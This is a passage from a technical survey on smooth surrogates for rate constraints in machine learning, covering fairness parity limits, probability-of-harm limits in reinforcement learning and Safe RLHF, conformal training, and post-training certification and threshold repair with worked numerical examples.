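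They also prove that the penalty can overwhelm the prediction loss entirely. Take a feature that is never negative and is more common in the favoured group, A. Lowering its weight reduces the relaxed difference without limit. It also worsens the predictions, but the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the change in the weight, and only for positive examples that have the feature. Once λ exceeds

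λ* = q·μ₁ / (μ_A − μ_B)

the penalty falls faster than the loss rises, and the objective has no minimum. Here q is the share of examples that are positive, μ₁ is the feature's average among them, and μ_A and μ_B are its averages in the two groups. Suppose 5% of group A and 1% of group B have the feature, and 1% of all examples both have it and are positive. Then λ* is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25.

On the Adult data, the feature for jobs in protective services gave a λ* of about 0.066. Few people have such jobs, so accuracy barely changed even though the predicted probabilities became much worse. The penalty rewards only a lower signed difference, so a two-sided limit on the relaxed difference would prevent this runaway.

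Neural networks are more prone to this problem because they can learn features that make λ* small. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a deep image network on CelebA, and the straight-line surrogate failed almost immediately, with average log-likelihoods 1,000 times worse than those of the other surrogates. The problem was milder on a second set of face photographs and on Yelp reviews, where training started from networks that already had useful features.

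A sigmoid avoids the problem because the relaxed difference stays between −1 and 1. The sigmoid gave slightly lower accuracy on the large datasets, and Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect additional local optima are the cause. Their alternative is the log-sigmoid surrogate, log(1 + exp(s)), which is also the logistic loss on a negative example. For a constraint on false positive rates, the penalty therefore only changes the weights of the negative examples. If each group's negative examples make up 30% of the data and λ is 0.06, those in the group with more false positives get a weight of 1 + 0.06/0.3, or 1.2, and those in the other group get 0.8.

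They also conclude from the factor of two that meeting some limit on the sigmoid rates guarantees meeting the original constraint, but such a limit would be far too strict to use. To guarantee that group A's true rate exceeds group B's by at most 5 points, group A's sigmoid rate would have to be at least 47.5 points below group B's.

### Scores far from the threshold

Extreme scores also affect the error in the relaxed difference, which Yao and colleagues express as the gap in group A minus the gap in group B. With a straight line, a person who scores +10 counts as 10 instead of 1, so they contribute −9 to their group's sum. With a sigmoid, no one contributes more than 0.5 in either direction.

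Yao and colleagues measured how common extreme scores are by training logistic regression on three datasets and counting the test scores that a box plot would mark as outliers. These made up 7.61% of the points in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank Marketing, and almost all were on the positive side. If 7.6% of a group scored +10, they would add 0.76 to its average score but only 0.076 to its true rate. The distortion cancels if both groups have similar extreme scores, so these percentages identify a possible source of error but don't measure its size.

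Yao and colleagues recommend the sigmoid σ(w·s), where w is the slope, and choose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on validation data. They also extend their bound on the true difference to allow for some scores near the threshold. The extension inherits the mistake that the lending example exposed in the original bound. A correct version is

true difference ≤ ε + 2γ + ½ · (k_A/N_A + k_B/N_B)

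where ε is the limit on the relaxed difference, and k_A and k_B are the numbers of people in each group whose sigmoid value is more than γ away from the indicator. With w = 8 and γ = 0.05, these are the people with scores within about 0.37 of the threshold. If they make up 10% of each group, the bound is ε plus 20 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that dealing with extreme scores would tighten the bound, but extreme scores already meet its condition. Only scores near the threshold count as exceptions.

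They then trained linear classifiers with each surrogate as a penalty. The table gives test accuracy and then the average absolute difference between the groups' rates, in percentage points, with its standard deviation.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8%, 18.2 ± 1.8 | 91.0%, 19.2 ± 0.3 | 66.6%, 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| Straight line | 81.0%, 6.0 ± 2.0 | 89.2%, 3.7 ± 4.1 | 63.6%, 3.9 ± 2.2 |
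| Log-sigmoid | 80.8%, 5.2 ± 2.5 | 89.4%, 4.3 ± 3.8 | 62.9%, 3.9 ± 2.1 |
| Hinge | 80.8%, 5.1 ± 2.5 | 89.1%, 3.5 ± 3.7 | 62.5%, 3.3 ± 2.1 |
| Sigmoid, w = 1 | 80.2%, 3.3 ± 1.1 | 88.9%, 2.1 ± 4.4 | 62.9%, 3.4 ± 1.3 |
| Sigmoid, adjustable w | 80.5%, 2.9 ± 1.0 | 88.9%, 1.4 ± 3.1 | 62.7%, 3.0 ± 1.8 |

The adjustable sigmoid had the smallest average difference on all three datasets. On Adult, both sigmoids also varied less between runs than the surrogates without an upper limit. The large standard deviations for Bank Marketing suggest that a few runs had much larger differences than the rest, since an absolute difference cannot be negative.

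The straight-line relaxation did much better on Adult here than in Lohaus and colleagues' results, probably because all the classifiers here are linear. The adjustable sigmoid also came within 3 points of parity at an error of 19.5%, so a classifier can get close to parity on Adult without giving almost everyone the same prediction.

Yao and colleagues use a penalty weight rather than a limit and report only test results, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the relaxation. Part of the adjustable sigmoid's small advantage over the plain one may come from extra tuning, since the plain sigmoid is one of its five settings.

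### Rescaling one group's surrogate

Yao and colleagues also try to remove the gap during training, with a method they call the balanced surrogate. It keeps the surrogate φ for group A and uses λ·φ for group B. After each round of training, the algorithm counts the true difference D and computes the λ that would make the relaxed difference equal to it:

λ = (average of φ over A − D) / average of φ over B

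Suppose the average sigmoid value is 0.40 in group A and 0.38 in group B, so the relaxed difference is 0.02, while the true difference is 0.10. Multiplying group B's average by λ = 0.30/0.38, or about 0.79, raises the relaxed difference to 0.10. The algorithm then retrains with a smoothed update of λ and stops when λ changes by less than 0.01.

The correction is exact only for the model that produced the counts, and it can fail when the gap is largest. For the lender with scores of +0.01 and −0.01, the formula gives λ = −1. A negative weight makes no sense, so in such cases the algorithm stops and returns to the ordinary surrogate.

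The correction reduced the average difference in eight of the nine pairings of a dataset with an unbounded surrogate, and left the ninth unchanged. On Adult, for example, the linear surrogate's difference fell from 6.0 points to 5.3. With the two sigmoid surrogates, the correction reduced the difference in three cases and increased it in three. The adjustable sigmoid's difference on Adult rose from 2.9 points to 3.7. Yao and colleagues suggest that matching the training count too closely may be a form of overfitting.

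### How much of the difference is sampling error

Even a classifier with exactly equal rates in the population will show some difference on a test set. Yao and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the measured difference is at most

½ · √(1/N_A + 1/N_B)

Each test set is a quarter of its dataset, so the formula gives a standard deviation of at most 1.0 point for Adult, 2.3 for Bank Marketing and 2.8 for COMPAS. The average absolute difference from sampling alone is about 80% of the standard deviation, which is at most 0.8, 1.8 and 2.2 points respectively.

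Sampling error could therefore account for much of the 3.0 to 3.9 point gaps that remain on COMPAS after training with a surrogate, since the rates there are probably close enough to 50% for the limit to be nearly exact. The COMPAS results are therefore weak evidence for preferring one surrogate over another. On Adult, sampling error is too small to explain why the gap was 6.0 points with the straight line and 2.9 with the adjustable sigmoid.

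The sampling error in a measured gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The Bank Marketing dataset has 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other. Yao and colleagues give a 95% limit on the sampling error, but their formula uses only the total number of people and gives 1.3 points for this dataset's test set. The correct form of the same inequality is √(½·ln 40·(1/N_A + 1/N_B)), where N_A and N_B are the group sizes in the test set, and it gives 6.3 points. Yao and colleagues also found that duplicating members of the smaller group in the training data, or removing members of the larger one, made the trained classifiers fairer, though sometimes less accurate.

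Bendekgey and Sudderth give more direct evidence of sampling error by plotting training and test results for the same logistic regression models. They also ran SearchFair on face photographs and found that exact parity on the training data did not guarantee exact parity on the test data.

Measuring parity precisely requires a large test set. When approval rates are near 50%, each group needs about 80,000 people to bring the standard deviation of the difference between their rates down to 0.25 percentage points. Measuring the relaxation gap on the training data doesn't require such a large sample, because a developer can compute the true and relaxed differences for the same people and subtract one from the other.

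## Models that sample their outputs: policies and language models

The classifiers in the fairness experiments compare a score with a threshold, so their rates jump as the parameters change. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually samples one according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions, and it often samples them in the same way. The probability that such a model produces a bad output is already smooth in its parameters, so training can limit that probability without a sigmoid.

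### The score-function gradient

Write π_θ(y) for the probability that a model with parameters θ produces output y for a given prompt. The probability of a bad output is a sum over all possible outputs:

P(bad) = Σ π_θ(y) · I(y is bad)

The indicator still jumps between 0 and 1, but it depends only on the output. Changing θ changes only the probabilities π_θ(y), which are smooth. Since ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y)·∇log π_θ(y), the gradient is

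∇P(bad) = Σ π_θ(y) · I(y is bad) · ∇log π_θ(y) = E[I(y is bad) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs. Training can estimate it by sampling N outputs, labelling each one, adding up ∇log π_θ(y) for the bad ones and dividing by N. For a language model, log π_θ(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens, which is easy to differentiate. The labels can come from a person or any program, because nothing has to differentiate them. (The name comes from statistics, where "score" means ∇log π, not the number that a classifier compares with a threshold.)

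The same formula works for a policy that takes a sequence of actions. The probability of the sequence also depends on how the environment responds, but those factors do not contain θ, so they drop out of the gradient. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) presents its formula as the first explicit gradient for a constraint on the probability of staying safe. However, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) cites methods from 2005 onwards that assign a cost of 1 to any run that breaks the limit, so the probability of breaking it is an ordinary expected cost.

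### Rare violations make the gradient noisy

Suppose a model chooses between a harmful and a harmless reply, and the harmful one has probability p = σ(s). The gradient with respect to s is p(1 − p). Each sampled reply contributes 1 − p to the estimate if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, so the standard deviation of the estimate, relative to the gradient, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). With 256 samples this gives:

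| Probability of harm | Relative standard deviation | Batches with no harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | practically none |
| 2% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 198% | 77% |

A batch with no harmful reply gives a gradient of zero. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average violation rate, from the indicator. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's outputs. But when p is 2%, it only reduces the relative variance for a single sample from 49 to 47.

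### The same probability, computed two ways

In the two-reply example, a sigmoid of slope 1 gives the same probability and gradient as the score-function method gives on average. Both are unbiased if the deployed system samples its replies, since the sigmoid is exact for a system that decides at random. The sigmoid has lower variance because it computes the probability directly, without sampling replies. It can do this only because there are two options. A language model has too many possible replies to add up their probabilities, so it has to sample.

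If the deployed system always picks the likelier reply, both methods train on the wrong rate and are off by the same amount. A language model does this under greedy decoding, where it takes the most probable token at every step. As with Filters 1 and 2, the rate used in training can be too high or too low. Under a 5% limit, a model with an 8% chance of harm on every prompt fails when it samples but never produces the harmful reply under greedy decoding. A model with a 60% chance of harm on 8% of prompts and none on the rest passes when it samples, with a rate of 4.8%, but fails under greedy decoding, with a rate of 8%.

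The factor-of-two guarantee still holds with two options but fails with more. If the model has a 2% chance of starting with a word that leads to harm and a 1% chance of starting with each of 98 harmless words, sampling causes harm 2% of the time and greedy decoding causes it every time. Among K options, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/K, so the greedy rate for a single choice is at most K times the sampled rate. This bound is too loose to be useful for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

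*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) studies a similar switch for a controller whose final state must be within a tolerance of a target. Training limits the average violation over randomised runs, but the trained policy acts without noise. The paper proves that if the final state depends linearly on the actions, the noiseless policy exceeds the tolerance by no more than the randomised runs do on average. If the dependence is nonlinear, its curvature can make the noiseless policy's violation larger than that average.

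That proof applies to the size of the violation, which is a convex function of the final state, and does not extend to the number of violations. If the noiseless policy lands just outside the tolerance, noise can move roughly half the runs inside it. Removing the noise then raises the violation rate from about 50% to 100%. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses how much training data a method needs for its policy to be optimal and feasible after the noise is removed.

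### What Safe RLHF limits

Safety training for language models often limits an average cost instead of a probability. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give replies that people prefer. They used human judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Their stated goal was a cost of at most 0 for every reply to every prompt. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they required only that the average cost be at most −d, where d is a setting the developer chooses.

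The cost model learns to give harmful replies a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The cost is thus a score with a threshold of 0, and limiting its average replaces the indicator with a straight line. As with the straight-line surrogates earlier, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If 90% of replies have a cost of −1 and the 10% that are harmful have a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of 0. A model whose replies are 90% harmful also passes if those replies have a cost of +0.1 and the rest have a cost of −1, because the average is −0.01. The limit can also be too strict. A model with a cost of −1 on 99% of replies and +150 on 1% fails, with an average of 0.51.

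Lowering the limit on the average cost can restore a guarantee if costs are bounded below. If no cost is below −1, Markov's inequality implies that the harmful share is at most 1 plus the average cost. An average of −0.1 allows up to 90% harmful replies. Guaranteeing at most 5% requires an average of −0.95, which forces nearly every reply close to the minimum cost.

The average can still be a useful training signal. Over three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of replies that human labellers marked as harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. In the later rounds, they also added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the cost limit was not the only cause. In a separate experiment, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) found that about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe near the end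 of Safe RLHF training. The paper calls the offsetting of unsafe replies by safe ones "safety compensation" and prevents it by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0). An average of exactly 0 then requires every reply to be safe. With a positive limit, many slightly harmful replies can still pass, because a reply with a cost of 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the total.

The average-cost limit remains common. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adopts it because a limit on every possible reply is hard to enforce with neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test on held-out data before deployment, but the test gives confidence only about the average cost, not the share of harmful replies.

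The learned cost is also only an estimate of harm. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified 85.8% of test replies as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that such cost models penalise harmless replies for containing words such as "lock picking", and trains a classifier on safe and unsafe labels instead. Averaging such a classifier's predicted probabilities would give a sigmoid rate. But when Dai and colleagues used a safety classifier's raw outputs as costs, harmlessness improved much less than with their own cost model.

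### Limiting the probability in reinforcement learning

Average limits were already standard in reinforcement learning, perhaps because researchers lacked a gradient for the probability of an unsafe run, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) suggest in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They compare a limit on the probability that a run is ever unsafe with a limit on the average share of unsafe time steps. Suppose a run has 100 steps and at most 5% of runs may be unsafe. With an average share of at most 5%, every run could still be unsafe for five steps. Lowering that limit to 0.05% guarantees the 5% rule, because a run then has at most 0.05 unsafe steps on average, and the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that average. But the lower limit also rejects some policies that the rule allows, such as one that is unsafe for ten steps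 in 2% of runs.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) compares two limits on overload in a simulated power grid with a battery. The probability limit allows at most a 15% chance that the total overload exceeds a threshold. The average limit is stricter. It keeps the average total overload below 15% of the threshold, which guarantees the probability limit by Markov's inequality. The best policy under the average limit earned 4.455, 0.2% less than the 4.464 earned under the probability limit. For policies that choose actions at random, Lu and Yi use the score-function gradient with violation indicators and no sigmoid. They also tighten the limit during training to allow for errors.

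Tangri and Calliess avoid the noise from rare violations by limiting the mean and variance of the cost. If a run's total cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds a limit ℓ:

P(cost > ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²), if μ < ℓ

For a violation limit of 2%, this requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below ℓ, whereas about 2 would be enough if the cost were normally distributed. But every run with a nonzero cost contributes to the estimate. Under some assumptions, Tangri and Calliess prove that this estimate's relative variance stays bounded as the violation limit shrinks, while the relative variance of the indicator estimate grows in proportion to 1/(pN).

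They tested several methods on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit: a walking robot with an energy budget (EcoAnt), a robot that must avoid hazards (PointGoal), and a walk across an icy grid (IcyLake). The table gives the true violation rates over the second half of training, averaged over 30 runs.

| Constraint | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
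| Indicator | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| CVaR | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Cantelli | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The indicator method exceeded the limit on all three tasks, although it uses exactly the original constraint. The excess must therefore come from the optimisation, including noisy estimates and the approximations in each update. The CVaR constraint is stricter than the original, so the CVaR method's excess on EcoAnt must also come from the optimisation. A second CVaR method did worse, with a violation rate of 35.4% on IcyLake.

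The Cantelli method was the only one below the limit on all three tasks, but it earned much less reward. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for the indicator method. It also failed to satisfy its own constraint in every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal. The typical mean cost was 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. The policies stayed within the 2% rule only because Cantelli's inequality is so loose.

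Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, apply a probability limit to sepsis treatment, where a patient can become unsafe between a doctor's visits. They add a safety margin at each visit to cover the time until the next one. In a simulator of one patient, two versions of the method that also chose when to visit kept 100% and 99.6% of runs safe. With the same two optimisers but equally spaced visits, 0.6% and 4.6% of runs were safe. This comparison mainly tests the timing of visits, not the choice of surrogate.

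### Limiting the tail in language models

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. They compare each quantile of the trained model's costs with the same quantile for a reference model, add up the improvements, and require the total to reach a set level. The gradient multiplies ∇log π by indicators of whether a reply's cost is below each quantile, so it is a score-function gradient for many thresholds at once. The method smooths the comparison between quantiles but not the indicators.

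The constraint ignores quantiles that get worse, so it does not by itself prevent more harm in the tail. Suppose half of the reference model's replies have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5. A new model with costs of −40 and +15 improves the lower half by 30, which counts as an average improvement of 15. This meets the level of 10 required in the experiments, even though the harmful half has become worse. Giving weight only to the highest costs, as CVaR does, prevents this.

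The experiments fit this explanation. The cost model classified 55% of replies as safe before the constrained training and 93% after Safe RLHF with an average-cost limit of −10. The new method reached 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR weights. Training used the same cost model, so these percentages are not an independent measure of safety. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

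Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often fine-tuning damages a model's safety. For each of 5,000 prompts with a safe reference answer, they measure how much the answer's log probability has fallen since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of the answers may fall by more than 0.1, or about 10% in probability. They replace the violation count with a hinge surrogate of width 0.1, which never undercounts violations but counts an answer whose log probability falls by 5 as 50 violations. Each training step changes the fine-tuning gradient as little as possible to keep the hinge constraint satisfied.

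They fine-tuned three models to classify sentiment, using data in which half the examples were harmful. The table gives the share of 700 harmful prompts for which a separate classifier flagged the model's reply.

| Model | Original | After safety training | Fine-tuned, no defence | Fine-tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
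| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept each model's share of harmful replies close to its level before fine-tuning. That level was far above 5%, because the limit applies to the probabilities of fixed reference answers, not to the replies the model samples. For two of the three models, the earlier safety training had also raised the share of harmful replies, and the constraint preserved the higher level. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work apply the constraint to the model's own replies.

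## Checking and repairing the constraint after training

After training, a developer can run the model on fresh data and count its decisions. Counting requires no gradient, so it measures the true rate whichever surrogate was used in training. If the rate is too high or needlessly low, several repairs can bring it closer to the limit. The worked examples below are direct calculations unless the text names a source.

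### Certifying a limit on held-out data

Suppose a developer sets aside n harmless messages that play no part in training, and the finished filter blocks a share r of them. If the messages are independent draws from the population that the filter will face, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample is misleading:

P(population rate ≥ r + t) ≤ exp(−2·n·t²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for t gives an allowance of t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 messages and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), t is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured rate of 8.7% is low enough to certify a limit of 10%. Certifying the 5% rule would require a measured rate of about 3.8% or lower. Halving the allowance requires four times as many messages.

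Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rate, which makes it loose for rates far from 50%. With an exact binomial test on the same 10,000 messages, a measured rate of 9.5% is low enough to certify the 10% limit, and about 4.6% is low enough for the 5% limit.

The test has to run the system as it will be deployed, with the same threshold. For a language model, the test also has to use the same decoding method, because the rate of harmful replies can differ between sampling and greedy decoding.

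### What invalidates the certificate

When many models are tested on the same data, one that violates the constraint is likely to pass by chance. If 100 filters all block slightly more than the rule allows, a test with 95% confidence passes each of them with a probability of up to 5%. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one filter passes would be up to 99.4%. A developer who fixes the list of K models in advance can correct for this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). For 100 models and 10,000 messages, this raises the allowance from 1.2 points to 1.9. The correction is too small if earlier test results influence which models the developer trains next. A final test on untouched data avoids both problems.

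The certificate also fails if the inputs change. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of the harmless messages in the test population, but 2% of future harmless messages come from a source missing from the test. The filter might block all of those, which would raise the share of harmless messages it blocks to 6.9%. Testing a larger sample from the old population would not reveal this. Cotter and colleagues warn that constraints may carry over less well to data from a different distribution.

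### Moving the threshold

The simplest repair is to change the threshold without changing the model. The filter that met a relaxed limit of 5% at slope 1 blocked only about 4 in 10,000 harmless messages. Lowering its threshold from 0 to about −1.7 raises the share of harmless messages blocked to 5%. If the scores of harmful messages are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the share of harmful messages caught rises from 50% to about 96%.

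The developer can choose the threshold on held-out data without increasing the 1.2-point allowance, because by the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality the same allowance covers every threshold at once. The main drawback is that the repair keeps the ranking of inputs that training produced, which may not be the best ranking for a 5% limit.

There may be no threshold that gives the right rate if many inputs share one score. Suppose 2% of harmless messages score above some value and another 8% score exactly that value. A threshold can block 2% or 10% of harmless messages, but nothing in between. To block 5%, the filter must also block three-eighths of the tied messages, chosen at random. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) shows that a randomised threshold can outperform every deterministic classifier in such cases.

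A single threshold may also be unable to meet several limits at once. If a filter catches only 90% of harmful messages when it blocks 5% of harmless ones, no threshold will give it 95% recall while blocking at most 5% of harmless messages. A limit on churn can also be impossible to meet. If the old model accepted half of all examples and the new model's scores are unrelated to the old model's decisions, churn is 50% at every threshold.

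### Conformal training

Conformal prediction adjusts a threshold for a classifier with many classes. The classifier returns a set of classes, and the method guarantees that the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

In one common version, the set includes every class whose predicted probability is at least τ. To choose τ, the developer ranks the probabilities that the model gave to the true classes of held-out examples. With 999 examples and a target of 99%, τ is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. A new example from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the probability given to its true class falls below τ at most 1% of the time. This argument holds for any model, but if the model is poor, the sets must be large to reach the target.

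Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, train the model to keep these sets small. The size of a set is a count of indicators, so they replace each indicator with a sigmoid:

membership of class k = σ((probability of k − τ) / T)

T is the temperature, the inverse of the slope. Each training step splits a batch in half. One half is used to compute τ with a smooth version of sorting, and the other to compute the soft set sizes. The loss penalises sizes above 1. After training, the developer discards the sigmoid, the smooth sorting and the training values of τ, and calibrates on held-out data in the usual way. An error in the sigmoid can therefore make the sets larger than necessary, but it cannot invalidate the coverage guarantee.

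The table gives average set sizes at 99% coverage. The cumulative rule adds classes in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. The conformal results use an extra loss term that rewards covering the true class.

| Dataset | Threshold rule, ordinary training | Threshold rule, conformal training | Cumulative rule, ordinary training | Cumulative rule, conformal training |
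|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Conformal training reduces set size more with the cumulative rule than with the threshold rule, but switching rules achieves part of that reduction without retraining. On CIFAR-100, switching an ordinary model to the threshold rule gave smaller sets than conformal training with the cumulative rule. Without the extra loss term, conformal training with the threshold rule did not shrink the sets on EMNIST and made them slightly larger on CIFAR-100.

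Training from scratch this way lowered ordinary accuracy by 2–6%. It also failed with batches of 100 on MNIST, probably because 50 calibration examples are too few to locate a 1% quantile.

Calibration restores only the coverage guarantee. Stutz and colleagues also used soft memberships to discourage sets that mix human-made and natural things. On CIFAR-100, the share of human-made examples whose sets included a natural class fell from 40.1% to 15.8%, but no theorem guarantees this reduction, and the average set grew to 16.5 classes. The coverage guarantee holds only on average over classes and calibration sets, so difficult classes may have lower coverage. With 999 calibration examples, coverage varies from one calibration set to another around 99%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

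Later work tries to match the training signal more closely to the real set size. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) argues that smooth estimates of set size may be inaccurate and leave the real sets too large. *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) minimises set size by nesting one optimisation problem inside another, and points out that finding the exact threshold after each update would require sorting the scores of the whole training set. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) adapts training by class and keeps the standard calibration step.

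Developers can also apply conformal training to the last layer of an existing model, as *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) does with held-out data. If they then calibrate on the same data, the ranking argument no longer holds, because the model has adapted to those examples.

### A shift that covers every input

Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, also removes a smooth function after training in this way, but aims for a guarantee at every input instead of a limit on a rate. The goal is to replace a complicated constraint f(x) ≤ 0 with a simpler one that is satisfied only at points that also satisfy the original. Only the sign of f matters, so training fits tanh(10·f̂(x)) to tanh(10·f(x)), where f̂ is the simpler function. This tanh is a sigmoid of slope 20, stretched to run from −1 to 1.

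After training, Bemporad drops the tanh and searches for the lowest value of f̂ among points where f is positive. If that value is negative, f̂ wrongly accepts some points. Raising f̂ everywhere by slightly more than the magnitude of that value removes them all, but the shifted constraint also rejects some points that the original allows. In a two-dimensional example with a curved, non-convex region, the shift was 0.078 for a polygon and 0.036 for a small neural network.

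The guarantee holds only if the search finds the true minimum. Bemporad proves that a long enough search gets close when the function is Lipschitz, but the function being minimized here jumps wherever f changes sign. Exhaustive search is also plausible only with a few input dimensions, so the method would not suit a message filter.

### Separate thresholds for groups

A single threshold rarely makes two groups' approval rates equal. In the earlier example, both groups' scores have a mean of −1, but the standard deviation is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, so a shared threshold gives parity only when it approves half of each group. To approve 20% of each group, the lender needs a threshold of −0.16 for group A and 0.68 for group B.

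The lender then refuses about 14% of group B despite scores that would earn approval in group A. It must also know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may forbid. Each threshold depends on only one group's data, so it is less reliable when that group is small. With 1,000 held-out people in each group, the 95% allowance for the difference between two rates is 6.1 percentage points.

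In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues developed a correction of this general kind for equalised odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. The correction fits only a few numbers to the held-out data, so its accuracy on new data does not depend on the size of the model. But it works only if changing those numbers can satisfy the constraint without ruining the predictions.

### Training again with a different limit

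A developer can also change the relaxed limit and retrain until the true count is right. At slope 5, the lender's relaxed limit of 20% led to only 11.2% approvals, and a relaxed limit of 25.9% gives exactly 20%. The right correction depends on the training method as well as on the sigmoid. For the 80% rule, the limit has to be tightened to 74.1% if the developer stabilises training on a single cut-off, but to 71.1% if training produces the equilibrium mixture.

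Each attempt requires a training run, and a small change in the limit can lead to a very different model. Some tighter limits are also impossible to meet. Under a 10% rule, the factor of two means the relaxed limit must be 5%, but at slope 5 the lender's relaxed rate never falls below 13.7%.

Tightening the relaxed limit may not help at all when the constraint is on the difference between groups. The lender that scores group A at +0.01 and group B at −0.01 has a relaxed difference of 0.5 percentage points. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.1 percentage points, training can meet the new limit by shrinking the scores to ±0.002, and the model will still approve everyone in group A and no one in group B.

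Some slack is useful even when training uses the true rate. Cotter and colleagues recommend it because constraints often fail by a small amount on new data, especially when the training sample is small. The certification allowance is a guide to how much slack to add. For example, a developer who plans to certify a 5% limit with Hoeffding's inequality and 10,000 messages should aim for a rate below 3.8%.

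### Choosing among saved models

Training usually produces many models along the way, and a developer can save some of them and count the decisions each one makes. In the seven experiments by Cotter and colleagues, the "best iterate" beat the last model on test data in four and performed similarly in the other three. For Map Intent, the best iterate was also the model that the shrinking step had chosen.

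The selection rule balances each model's rank on loss against its rank on violations, so it can choose a model that violates the constraints. On Business Entity, the best iterate from training with swap regret violated the training constraints by 6.8 points, although a mixture of models from the same run satisfied them all. An operator with a firm limit should first discard every model that violates it, then choose the remaining model with the lowest loss.

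This repair can only select a model that training produced. When the lender's training cycled under the 80% limit, every cut-off was either 0 or between 0.5 and 1. The best permitted choice approves 50% of applicants, 30 points below the limit. Moving that model's threshold would raise approvals to 80%.

### Separate data for the multipliers

A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data because the model has adapted to the training examples. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by splitting the data. The algorithm updates the model using one part, and updates the multipliers by counting the model's decisions on the other, the validation set. The validation set therefore influences the model only through the multipliers.

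In their first algorithm, each model step uses multipliers rounded to a grid. Every point on the grid leads to one model, which depends only on the training part. The validation set can therefore only select from a fixed list, and the correction for testing many models applies. If each constraint's values span a range of 1, the allowance is

√([m·ln(10·B/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / (2n))

where m is the number of constraints, n is the size of the validation set, ε is an optimisation tolerance, and B is the largest absolute value that the objective or any constraint can take, including the surrogates. With one constraint, B = 1, ε = 0.01 and 10,000 harmless validation messages, the allowance at 95% confidence is 2.3 points for a model of any size. The VC bound from earlier allowed 14.6 points for a linear filter with only 20 inputs. With ten constraints, the allowance grows to 6.1 points.

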